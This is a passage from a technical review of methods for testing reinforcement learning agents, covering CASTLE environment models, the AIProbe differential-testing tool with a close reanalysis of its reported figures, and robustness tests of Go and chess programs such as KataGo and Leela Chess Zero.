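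In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) also took advantage of a discrete environment. They defined safety properties for several Atari games and checked agents against them exactly, with access only to the game emulator. The best available agents reliably satisfied very few of the properties, and every agent violated several critical ones. To make the agents safer, Giacobbe and Kroening explored possible game states a limited number of steps ahead and blocked unsafe actions.

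### Clusters instead of exact states

The Mario search recognises states by equality, so it would not work in a continuous environment without changes. A year later, some of the same researchers developed CASTLE, which builds a finite model of a continuous environment. Tappler and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Record 2,500 episodes of a trained agent.
2. If the state has many dimensions, reduce it to the features that best predict which action the agent took.
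3. Group the states into clusters with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of k centres.
4. Label the start of each episode and whether it ended in success or failure.
5. Combine the recorded sequences of clusters and actions into a tree, then merge branches whose futures are statistically similar. This produces a Markov decision process with a finite number of states.
6. Compute the policy that is most likely to reach the goal in this model, run it in the real environment, add the new episodes to the data and rebuild the model.

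The models are far smaller than the recordings behind them:

| Task | Steps in the first 2,500 episodes | Clusters | States in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 210,000 | 256 | 472 |
| Lunar Lander | 560,000 | 512 | 1,122 |
| Mountain Car | 300,000 | 256 | 363 |
| CartPole | 500,000 | 128 | 213 |

A model can have more states than clusters because CASTLE keeps two states with the same cluster separate if they lead to different future behaviour. While a policy runs, it is uncertain which model state matches the real one, so CASTLE tracks up to four candidates and assigns each a probability. After every step, it gives more weight to candidates whose cluster centres are close to the real state.

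The models were accurate enough to control the tasks, though often less well than trained agents. In Mountain Car, the policy from the model earned an average reward of −136, compared with −110 for the agent that supplied the episodes. In Lunar Lander, the policy landed 81% of the time when Tappler and colleagues chose the features by hand, but only 35% of the time when the features were chosen automatically. None of the four tasks has more than eight numbers in its state, so these results don't show whether clustering would work for BipedalWalker, which has 24.

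An action's outcome is also harder to predict from a cluster than from an exact state. Suppose the environment has no randomness, and an action leads to success from 80% of the states in a cluster and to failure from the rest. The model then shows an 80% chance of success, although the result from each state is certain. A tester who finds a dangerous cluster still has to run the agent from particular states inside it.

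### Finding differences that average reward hides

A conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), used CASTLE to compare pairs of agents. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes such an experiment in detail. A policy computed from the model first steers the environment into a chosen cluster. The agent under test then takes over, and the tester counts how often it fails. Muškardin tested a DQN and a PPO agent this way in ten important clusters per task, with up to 8,000 runs per cluster.

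In Lunar Lander, the two agents had almost the same average reward (280 for DQN and 283 for PPO), but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and PPO failed more often in all eight. In CartPole, both agents had perfect scores in ordinary evaluation, but their failure rates differed in six clusters, and DQN failed more often in all six.

The method doesn't check whether each failure was avoidable. But the steering policy is the same for both agents, so if one fails significantly more often, some of its failures were probably avoidable. Muškardin chose the clusters from the DQN agent's episodes alone, which may have favoured one of the agents. The experiment shows that average reward can hide large differences between agents. It doesn't show which training algorithm is safer, because it included only one agent of each kind per task.

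### Which methods need a finite list of actions

Several methods that can handle continuous configurations or states still require discrete actions:

- Boundary-state search tries every action before it gives up on a state.
- Action-coverage testing needs |A|^k tests per boundary state, where |A| is the number of actions. Ten actions and k = 3 already give 1,000.
- CASTLE chooses its features by sorting states according to the action taken. Muškardin gives this as the reason for the restriction. Its learned model also describes what follows from each action separately.
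- STARLA groups states by their action values, so it has the same restriction.

A tester could replace a continuous action with a few fixed levels. Five levels are manageable in Mountain Car Continuous, where the action is one number. The humanoid's action has 21 numbers, so five levels for each give 5^21, or about 480 trillion, possible actions per step. Fixed levels also make a dead end less certain, because even if all five lead to a crash, a value between two of them might have avoided it.

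Random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and Indago don't need a list of actions, because they alter the configuration and observe the result. The fuzzed traces from the Mario study would need only small changes for continuous spaces, such as a mutation that adds a random number to an action. However, the study's measure of newly visited states would have to group states into bins or clusters.

*Software Testing of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Popoola, 2024), a student dissertation, is a rare direct comparison of testing with discrete and continuous actions. It uses mutation testing, which plants faults and checks whether the tests detect them. Popoola extended an existing method from ordinary CartPole, which has discrete actions, to a version with continuous actions and found it virtually as effective there. The comparison covers PPO and A2C agents on one simple task. It measures how well tests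 detect planted faults, so it doesn't show whether trained agents fail differently with discrete and continuous actions.

### Early evidence from disturbed agents

Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, interfered with agents during an episode. They are useful background on how agents respond to mistakes, but neither searched for natural situations in which an agent fails.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues altered the observations of agents in CartPole and the Atari games Space Invaders and Pong, all of which have discrete actions. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a separate network to predict the agent's actions, with about 90% accuracy on average. They then calculated small changes to the observations that would make this network predict a different action, and gave the altered observations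 to the real agent.

In CartPole, these changes made the agent switch actions more often than random noise of the same size did. Yet in all three games, they lowered scores no more, or only marginally more, than noise did. The number of changed actions is a poor measure of the damage. One explanation is that many wrong actions are harmless. Another, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is that their network predicted less accurately once the attack had pushed the agent into unfamiliar states.

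In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) tested a PPO agent with continuous actions. The agent steered a simulated robot to a goal, and each action consisted of two numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a second agent to add deviations to these numbers to lead the robot to a different goal.

Lee and colleagues trained 20 such pairs on a task called Car-Goal. Agents that often chose actions at the limits, −1 or 1, resisted the interference better. This could be because the simulator cuts off values beyond the limits, so that an upward deviation has no effect on an agent that outputs 1, while an agent that outputs 0.5 can be pushed either way. But the result is a correlation, and the agents may have differed in other ways too.

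Extra training under attack roughly halved the number of times the robot reached the wrong goal. It also reduced the number of correct goals the agent reached without interference, from about 11.5 per episode to 9.4. Lee and colleagues warn that constantly switching between extreme actions would wear out real machinery, so resistance to this kind of disturbance is not always desirable.

### One wrong choice or gradual drift?

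None of the studies described here measures whether agents with discrete actions fail through one wrong choice while agents with continuous actions drift slowly off course.

The available evidence gives little support to the idea that agents with discrete actions fail through single wrong actions while agents with continuous actions fail through an accumulation of small errors. Zhao and colleagues state that a single wrong action usually does little harm, even though their agents have discrete actions. Lee and colleagues argue that a well-trained agent tends to correct a deviation at the next step, which would prevent drift. Both claims are assumptions behind the experiments, not results. There are also simple counterexamples. An agent in Mountain Car, which has discrete actions, can run out of time through many slightly mistimed pushes, and a car with continuous steering can hit a wall after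 one sharp turn.

How long an action lasts may matter more than whether it is discrete or continuous. A move in Go is permanent, but a robot controller may choose dozens of actions per second, so each action has little time to do harm before the next one can correct it. Comparing a Go agent with a walking robot would not separate the effects of these two differences.

In a deterministic environment, every run from a safe state to a crash contains a single decision that makes the crash unavoidable, which Jain and colleagues call a fault. A fault exists even if the car had been drifting towards the wall for the previous 50 steps, so finding one doesn't prove that the agent failed through a single mistake.

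A better test would replay each failed episode, change one action at a time and let the agent continue. A single correction should prevent the failure if one wrong choice caused it, but probably not if the agent keeps drifting. The tester could isolate the effect of the action space by testing two agents in the same simulator, one limited to three possible pushes (−1, 0 and 1) and the other able to choose any value from −1 to 1. Both agents should use the same training algorithm and have similar failure rates. The tester could then compare the share of each agent's failures that changing one action prevents.

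## AIProbe: one test method applied to a planner and to learned policies

When an agent crashes, a tester has to find out whether the crash was avoidable. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Anand, Mehta et al., 2025) presents AIProbe, a test method built around this check. AIProbe generates tasks, runs the agent on them, and has a separate search program try to solve the same tasks. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search found a solution and to the task if it didn't.

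Anand and colleagues claim that AIProbe applies to model-free and model-based agents in both discrete and continuous domains, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Only one of their five tasks has a planner, and only one has continuous actions. For the continuous-action task, they could not determine which failures were due to the agent.

### Spreading the tests evenly

AIProbe chooses its tests by Latin Hypercube sampling, which draws one value from each of n equal slices of a setting's range. It then combines the values of different settings at random to make n configurations. For a setting that ranges from a to b, the value in configuration i is

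x_i = a + (b − a) · (π(i) + u_i) / n,

where π is a random ordering of the numbers 0 to n − 1 and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Each setting has its own ordering.

A categorical variable, such as the direction the agent faces, has no numeric range to divide, so testers usually give each category an equal share of the range from 0 to 1 and draw a number from it. With four directions, 0.6 selects the third direction.

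Suppose a tester wants four grids for Lava, a game in which the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping on lava. The start column can be 1 to 8, the number of lava squares 0 to 11, and the direction north, east, south or west. One possible result is:

| Grid | Start column | Lava squares | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | north |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | west |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | south |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | east |

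Each quarter of each range appears exactly once. Four independent random draws would cover all four quarters of a given setting's range only 9% of the time.

But the even spread applies to each setting separately. This example has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of quarters, and four grids can cover only four of them. If an agent fails only when it starts in a particular column and faces a particular way, Latin Hypercube sampling is hardly better than random testing. It also ignores how the agent did on earlier tests, so AIProbe is closer to random testing than to fuzzing.

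### Searching for a plan

The search starts by estimating how far away the goal is. It divides each number in the state into bins and adds up the differences between the current state and the goal. In an example from the paper, the current state is in bins 100 and 72 and the goal is in bins 41 and 7, so the distance is

h = |100 − 41| + |72 − 7| = 59 + 65 = 124.

The search then works as follows:

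1. Draw h actions at random and simulate them from the current state.
2. If they lead to a failure, such as a crash, go back a step and try something else.
3. If they lead to the goal, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, calculate h again from the new state and continue from there.

From each state, the search tries up to N action sequences, and it stops exploring a branch at a fixed depth. The distance h determines how many actions the search draws but not which ones, so the search is not biased towards actions that lead to the goal.

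If this search fails, AIProbe verifies that the task is impossible by running a breadth-first search, which tries every plan of one action, then every plan of two actions, and so on. Tappler and colleagues had already used a backtracking search in testing, but only to find a single route through each Mario level, whereas AIProbe searches for a plan in every configuration it generates.

To do this, AIProbe needs a simulator that it can return to an earlier state. Its search is in effect a second planner that uses this simulator as a perfect model. AIProbe treats the agent as a black box, but it needs far more access to the environment than a fuzzer does.

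### A Lava grid by hand

In this small grid, the agent starts at the bottom left and faces east, towards the goal:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | free | free | free |
| Row 2 | free | lava | free |
| Row 1 | start | lava | goal |

The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Stepping on lava ends the episode in failure.

If each square is one bin and we ignore direction, the distance to the goal is 2, so the search draws two actions. If the first is "forward", the agent lands in lava and the search backtracks. A better draw is "left, forward", which takes the agent to row 2, where the distance is 3. Next, "forward, right, forward" takes it to the top of column 2, where the distance is still 3. Another "forward, right, forward" takes it to row 2 of column 3, where the distance is 1. A last "forward" reaches the goal.

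This plan has nine actions, each with three options, so a single random attempt has a 1 in 3^9 = 19,683 chance of producing exactly this plan. Longer plans with unnecessary turns would also work, but even here the search relies on backtracking and repeated draws.

A planner whose model leaves out the lava would move straight toward the goal two squares ahead and fail. AIProbe counts this failure as an agent error because the search has found a safe plan.

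If lava fills the free square at the top of column 2, the agent can no longer leave column 1, which has three squares. It can face four directions in each square, so there are 12 possible states. A breadth-first search visits all 12 without finding the goal, which proves the task is infeasible. Any agent would fail, so AIProbe no longer counts the failure as the agent's error.

### Five tasks and three planted faults

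In four of the five tasks, the agents learned their policies with PPO, a model-free algorithm. In Lava, Anand and colleagues gave the agent a model of the grid to plan with. They tested each agent as it was and then created three faulty variants: one with information missing from its state, one with a faulty reward function, and one with both faults.

| Task | Agent | Actions | Missing from the state | Fault in the reward |
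|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (avoiding another aircraft) | PPO | 5 discrete | distance to the other aircraft | different weight on distance |
| Cooperative Navigation | three PPO agents | 5 discrete each | positions of the other agents | no penalty for collisions |
| Flappy Bird | PPO | 2 discrete | heights of the pipes | no reward for passing a pipe |
| BipedalWalker | PPO | continuous | distance readings of the terrain ahead | no penalty for failing to stay upright |
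| Lava | planner with a supplied model | 3 discrete | whether a square contains lava | no penalty for lava |

Only Lava has discrete states. The paper describes Cooperative Navigation as having continuous states and actions, but lists five discrete moves for each agent.

The unmodified agents were public pretrained models, while Anand and colleagues made the faulty variants themselves. The variants may therefore also differ from the originals in how long or how well they were trained, and some of the extra errors could come from that difference rather than the planted fault. Lava doesn't have this problem because its planner doesn't learn.

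For each task, AIProbe generated at least ten batches of 10,000 configurations and searched for a plan for up to 90 minutes per configuration. The table gives the average number of tasks per batch that the search solved, and the share of them on which each agent failed:

| Task | Solved by the search | Unmodified agent | Faulty state | Faulty reward | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,185 | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
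| Cooperative Navigation | 9,939 | 1.0% | 47% | 34% | 91% |
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 20% | 61% | 56% | 49% |

Cooperative Navigation gives the clearest result. Three agents have to occupy three landmarks without colliding, and each planted fault makes them fail far more often. If the two faults caused failures independently, about 65% of tasks would fail with both present. The reported rate is 91%, which suggests that the faults make each other worse. The 34% is probably a little low. It is 39% with 20 batches, and the total number of failures listed for the first ten batches also implies about 39%.

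These percentages don't show whether planners are more reliable than learned policies, because the two were never tested on the same task. No planner played Flappy Bird, and no PPO agent played Lava.

### Why the planner made no errors

The correct planner in Lava solved all 3,185 feasible grids. This was almost inevitable because the planner has an accurate model, the environment is deterministic, and the grids are small enough to search completely. AIProbe's search uses the same movement rules, so if it can find a safe route, a planner that examines every possibility will find one too. The result shows that the two programs identify the same grids as solvable. This is a useful check on the software, since a programming mistake in either could have produced a mismatch, but it is weak evidence about planning agents in general. A planner with a learned model could mispredict a move, and one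 with a limited search budget could miss a route, but the Lava planner apparently had neither problem.

All three faulty planners failed on the same average number of grids per batch, 2,137.8, with the same standard deviation, 254.4, most likely because the three faults have the same effect. A planner without lava in its state can't distinguish lava squares from free ones, while a planner without a lava penalty can distinguish them but gains nothing by avoiding lava. Both therefore take the most direct route to the goal, as does the planner with both faults. If all three choose between equally short routes in the same way, they follow identical routes on every grid. In that case, the three counts amount to one measurement, and about a third of the grids had a direct route that happened to avoid lava.

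This explanation holds only if the model with the faulty reward also left out the rule that lava ends the episode, which it probably did. If the model had included that rule, the planner would have avoided lava even without a penalty, because entering lava would have ended the episode before the planner could collect the reward for reaching the goal.

The identical counts also show that AIProbe gives a developer little information about the cause of an error. It reports that the agent failed on a task that has a solution, but not whether the developer should repair the state, the reward or the search.

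### Faulty pilots that seem to do better

In ACAS Xu, the faulty agents made fewer than half as many errors as the unmodified one. Based on their logs, Anand and colleagues say the faulty agents avoided collisions by flying faster and covering more distance. But the five actions are to continue without a warning or to turn weakly or strongly to either side, and none of them changes the aircraft's speed. They may mean that the faulty agents got further from their starting points, which could happen if they turned less.

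The planted reward may not be much of a fault either. In the original, the agent earns γ + ρ/60,261 per step, where ρ is the distance to the other aircraft, and loses 100 points for coming too close. The altered version is γ + ρ/1,000,000. The paper describes this version as putting too much emphasis on distance, but dividing by a larger number makes the distance term about 17 times smaller. If the penalty stayed the same, avoiding a collision would matter more relative to everything else, so fewer collisions would not be surprising.

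There may be no puzzle to explain, because the paper gives three incompatible failure counts for the unmodified agent: 54 per 10,000 configurations in the comparison with other test methods, 263 on feasible tasks alone in the breakdown by cause, and 483 in a later comparison. If the first figure is correct, the agent's error rate is at most about 0.5%, and all three faulty agents do worse, as one would expect. Until someone reruns the experiment, the ACAS Xu results can't support a conclusion in either direction.

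### Flappy Bird and the tasks nobody solved

AIProbe generated 10,000 configurations per batch in Flappy Bird. The search solved 1,375, declared 933 infeasible, and ran out of time on the other 7,692 or so. The 20% error rate therefore covers only the solved tasks, which are less than a seventh of the total. They are probably not typical, since a task that is easy for a random search may also be easy for the agent.

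In the comparison with other test methods, the unmodified agent failed on 7,992 of the 10,000 configurations, so it completed 2,008. The search solved 1,375 tasks, and 268 of those were counted as agent errors, so the agent completed at most 1,107 of the tasks the search solved. If both sets of results describe the same runs, the agent also completed about 900 tasks for which the search found no plan.

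Each of those 900 runs solves its task, which proves that the task was feasible. Counting them brings the number of tasks known to be feasible to about 2,276. The agent's true error rate on feasible tasks could then be anywhere from 12%, if none of the remaining undecided tasks has a solution, to 78%, if all of them do. A tester can make use of the agent's successes with almost no extra work by running the agent first and searching only when it fails.

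More search time might not have helped much. A separate experiment with a 30-minute limit left 7,711 tasks undecided, almost the same as the 7,692 left undecided with the 90-minute limit. If each of those 7,692 tasks used its full 90 minutes, one batch would take about 11,500 hours of computing.

The Flappy Bird agent with both faults failed less often than either agent with a single fault. The difference in agent errors could be chance, because those counts vary widely between batches of tests. But the agent with both faults also failed less often over all configurations, 8,308 times compared with 9,355 for the faulty state and 9,605 for the faulty reward, and those counts vary by only about 100. Repeating the tests doesn't rule out luck in training. If Anand and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind, the agent with both faults may have turned out better by chance.

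### The comparison with two fuzzers

Anand and colleagues also compared AIProbe with the fuzzers MDPFuzz and CureFuzz on the unmodified agents. They gave each fuzzer 12 hours per run, in which it could test many more than AIProbe's 10,000 configurations. These are the average numbers of unique failures:

| Task | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9 | 17 | 54 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52 | 85 | 139 |
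| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 | 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 | 1,377 | 7,277 |
| Lava | 2,160 | 213,585 | 6,776 |

AIProbe leads on four of the five tasks without using feedback from the agent, which agrees with the finding of Kang and colleagues that random testing can beat most guided methods. The comparison omits ordinary random testing, so we can't tell whether Latin Hypercube sampling contributed anything.

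The BipedalWalker comparison is especially doubtful. The figures of 126 and 658 also appear in the original CureFuzz paper, so Anand and colleagues probably took them from there. The agent AIProbe tested failed on 79% of configurations, while the one Kang and colleagues tested failed on 1.6% of random ones. Some of that gap may come from a weaker agent and some from harder tracks. MDPFuzz kept every track passable. If AIProbe didn't, many of its 7,880 failures could have been unavoidable.

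In Lava, CureFuzz found 213,585 unique failures of the correct planner, about 32 times as many as AIProbe's 6,776. AIProbe ran only 10,000 tests, so it could not have reported more than 10,000. The planner never failed on a feasible grid in AIProbe's tests, so all of AIProbe's failures were on grids without a solution. If the same is true of CureFuzz's failures, neither method found an error in the planner. A tester who looked only at the failure count would wrongly conclude that the planner was very poor, which is a good reason to check feasibility.

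The paper also reports each method's coverage of the state space. It divides each dimension into 100 bins and defines coverage as the share of all bin combinations that the method's configurations reached. Flappy Bird's state has eight numbers, so there are 10^16 combinations, and 10,000 configurations can reach at most one in a trillion of them. Yet the paper gives AIProbe's coverage as 99.9, presumably a percentage. That figure would make sense if the paper measured each dimension separately, because Latin Hypercube sampling spreads the 10,000 values evenly across each dimension and so fills all 100 bins.

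The ACAS Xu figure doesn't fit the definition either. Five dimensions give 10^10 combinations, so 10,000 configurations can cover at most 0.000001 of them, or 0.0001%, but the paper reports 0.0081. The coverage figures seem to mix different units or methods of counting, so we can't use them to tell which test method explored more. BipedalWalker has a separate definition of coverage, based on types of ground, under which CureFuzz scores 0.42 and AIProbe 0.003.

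### Asking a language model for hard tasks

Anand and colleagues tried replacing Latin Hypercube sampling with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They described the agent and its abilities to the model and asked for 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. They report that these configurations consistently uncovered more failures, but their figures show a clear advantage only in ACAS Xu and Lava. In Cooperative Navigation, the unmodified agents failed 137 times on GPT-4o's configurations and 139 times on AIProbe's.

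The large gap in Flappy Bird, 7,885 failures for GPT-4o compared with 1,238 for AIProbe, seems to come from how failures were counted. The 1,238 is close to the sum of the agent errors (268) and the tasks judged infeasible (933), so it probably leaves out failures on undecided tasks. Elsewhere, the paper gives AIProbe's full count as 7,992, slightly more than GPT-4o's.

In Lava, the correct planner failed on 8,793 of GPT-4o's grids and 6,815 of AIProbe's. Since this planner fails only when there is no safe route, GPT-4o apparently produced more impossible grids. The faulty planners failed on 9,467 of GPT-4o's grids, 674 more than the correct planner, and these extra failures were avoidable. They had more than three times as many avoidable failures on AIProbe's grids. Anand and colleagues say they checked whether GPT-4o's tasks were feasible, but they report only total failures, so a generator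 can score higher by producing impossible tasks.

### What a failed search proves

When AIProbe finds a plan in a deterministic environment, anyone can replay the plan and confirm that the task is feasible. Failing to find one is much harder to interpret. Anand and colleagues compared their search with breadth-first search alone, on one batch of tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Task | Search | Solved | Judged infeasible | Out of time |
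|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
| | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Cooperative Navigation | breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
| | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |

In Lava, AIProbe and breadth-first search agree completely, as they should when there are few enough states to visit them all. In Flappy Bird, AIProbe judged 817 tasks infeasible, but breadth-first search could rule out only 20 in the same time. AIProbe is supposed to confirm such verdicts with its own breadth-first search, but it seems unlikely to have done so for all 817 tasks. It probably judged most of them infeasible only because its random search had tried all the sequences it was allowed.

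Breadth-first search scales poorly because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents with five moves each have 125 joint moves per step, which gives about 30 billion five-step plans. A search can save work by skipping states it has visited, but it can recognise continuous states only by their bins. Suppose it reaches two states in the same bin and only the second leads to the goal. If it explores the first, finds a dead end and skips the second, it will wrongly conclude that the task is infeasible. So even with discrete actions, an exhaustive search over binned states can't prove that a task is infeasible.

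The effect on the results is small in ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation, where the search solved over 99% of the tasks, but large in Flappy Bird.

Continuous actions make the problem worse, because no search can try them all. Suppose a car must steer through a narrow passage in 20 steps, and at each step only a fifth of the possible steering angles keep it off the walls. A randomly drawn sequence succeeds with probability 0.2^20, or about one in 100 trillion. A search could therefore draw a billion sequences and fail every time, even though the task is possible.

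For BipedalWalker, the only one of its five tasks with continuous actions, AIProbe reports total failures but no agent errors. The unmodified agent failed on 7,880 of 10,000 configurations, and each of the three faulty agents failed on all 10,000. According to the paper, agent errors are missing because the search assumes that the same actions always lead to the same result, and the physics engine isn't fully deterministic. With any randomness, a plan that worked once may fail the next time, and a fixed list of actions may keep failing where an agent that reacts to what it observes would succeed.

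Even a deterministic plan can set an unfair standard. AIProbe's search can try actions in the simulator and undo them when they fail, while the agent has one attempt and may not observe everything relevant. The Flappy Bird agent, for example, observes only the next two pipes. If the right height for passing the second pipe depends on the third, the search can find a way through by trial and error, but no policy limited to the agent's observations could do so reliably. AIProbe would still classify the failure as an agent error. That classification is useful to a developer who can add the missing observation, but misleading when comparing two agents that observe different things.

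A tester can sometimes prove that a task is infeasible without a search, by deriving a limit that holds for every possible action. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 8 metres per second each second needs at least 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the whole road 20 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the agent does. Such a proof covers the infinitely many possible braking and steering actions, but someone has to derive the limit for each environment. Without a plan or a proof, the tester should record the failure as undecided, as AIProbe does when it times out.

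## Testing agents that search ahead in board games

The Lava planner could examine every route on its small grid. No program can do that in Go, where a game lasts about 300 moves, so a Go agent has to evaluate most positions without playing them out.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

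### How the agent chooses a move

An agent in the style of AlphaZero has a neural network with two outputs. The policy output (often called the policy network) gives each legal move a probability, and the value output (the value network) estimates the chance of winning from a position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide each round into three steps:

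1. Selection: start at the current position and follow promising moves down the tree until they lead to a new position.
2. Evaluation: estimate the value of the new position, for example with the value network. If the game has ended there, use the actual result.
3. Backpropagation: include this number in the average value of every position along the path.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the selection rule for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. When it is the agent's turn in position x, the search follows the move c with the highest

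V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions explored after move c, and P(c) is the policy network's probability for c. S is the number of positions in the tree from a given point on, so S(c) is the number of times the search has visited c. The constant α controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term instead of adding it and follows the move with the lowest result.

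Suppose there are three legal moves, α = 1, and the search has made 50 visits:

| Move | P | Visits | V | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.60 × 7.07 / 31 = 0.137 | 0.687 |
| B | 0.39 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 × 7.07 / 21 = 0.131 | 0.731 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 × 7.07 / 1 = 0.071 | 0.521 |

The search visits B next. The final choice depends on the number of visits, so if the search stopped here, the agent would most likely play A, although B has the higher average.

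Because the search has not yet visited C, KataGo gives it a provisional value slightly below the average for the current position, here 0.45. Even if C wins the game at once, the search will not try it until 0.01 · √(S(x) − 1) makes up the difference. As long as B's average stays at 0.60, that takes more than 225 visits. A short search can therefore miss a winning move if the policy network gives it a very low probability.

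### The search budget as a test setting

The search budget is the number of visits the agent makes before each move. With one visit, the agent plays directly from its policy network. If the program offers this setting, a tester can raise the budget from one visit to several million without retraining the agent or looking inside it. Because the networks and the task stay the same, any change in the failures comes from the search.

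Few other comparisons isolate the effect of planning this well. However, KataGo trains its policy network to imitate the results of its own search, so the network without search is not a typical model-free agent.

### Adding meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions in which adding one or two irrelevant stones makes an agent miss an obvious move. Their oracle, the "examiner", is KataGo with 800 visits per move. A stone counts as irrelevant if placing it changes the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by at most 0.1 compared with passing. The stone must also lie inside territory that one of the players already controls, where people can easily see that it is irrelevant.

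The search works backwards through a recorded game. At each position, it first checks that the agent's judgement is sound, then adds one stone, or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it is. The agent fails if it now chooses a move that, according to the examiner, lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5. The failure counts only if the original move is still good and the new move is bad in both versions of the position. In a separate test, the agent fails if its own estimate of the chance of winning is wrong by at least 0.5.

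Working backwards saves time because a stone that serves a purpose late in the game probably served one earlier too, so the search doesn't need to check it again. A quick comparison with the examiner's result for the original position also rules out more than 99% of the altered positions. Together, these shortcuts usually make the method over 100 times faster than brute force.

Without search, all four Go programs that Lan and colleagues tested were easy to mislead. With up to two added stones, the method found a wrong move in 92% of games for KataGo, 97% for Leela Zero, 97% for ELF OpenGo and 96% for CGI. They then varied KataGo's budget on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

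| Visits per move | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

According to the abstract, KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of games, but the table lists a wrong estimate in 58% of games and a wrong move in 68%.

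A game counts toward these percentages as soon as one altered position in it causes an error, so they are not failure rates in the usual sense. With 50 visits, the method ran KataGo on about 89,500 positions per game, compared with 18,300 for the network alone. The sample is also small. The 68% is 13 out of 19 games, which is compatible with a true share from about 46% to 85%.

A short search seems to make the agent's moves worse. With five visits, one added stone was enough in all 19 games, compared with 16 when the network played without search, and the method needed only about 3,300 positions per game. This may be because added stones cause errors in the value network more easily than in the policy network, and even a short search relies on the value network.

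To check the oracle, Lan and colleagues showed 100 of the examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. The players recognised every wrong move the network made alone, but only 70% of those it made with search. The other 30% may be subtle mistakes, or the examiner may have misjudged them.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so an added stone makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they averaged the policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%, so some of the failures depend on the apparent history of the game as well as the stones on the board.

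### Rotated chessboards

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied metamorphic tests to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses the same kind of search. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the position's value, so the program should evaluate both versions equally. A tester can check this without an examiner, using only the evaluations that the program reports.

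With 400 visits per position, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. Such errors can affect real games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

Eight times as much search cut the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the type of test and the threshold. Each doubling of the search therefore removed 31% to 47% of those remaining. If the trend continued, removing 99% would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

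At 1,600 visits, guided testing with a genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling. But it found differences above 0.05 in only about 9% of positions, compared with 15% for random sampling.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second agent to beat KataGo from the normal starting position, without altering any positions, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Whenever this agent's tree search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, the search sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. The agent had grey-box access, meaning it could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights.

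One opponent, trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The opponent claims a small corner and leaves a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passes, the opponent passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, the scattered stones prevent KataGo from counting that area, so it loses.

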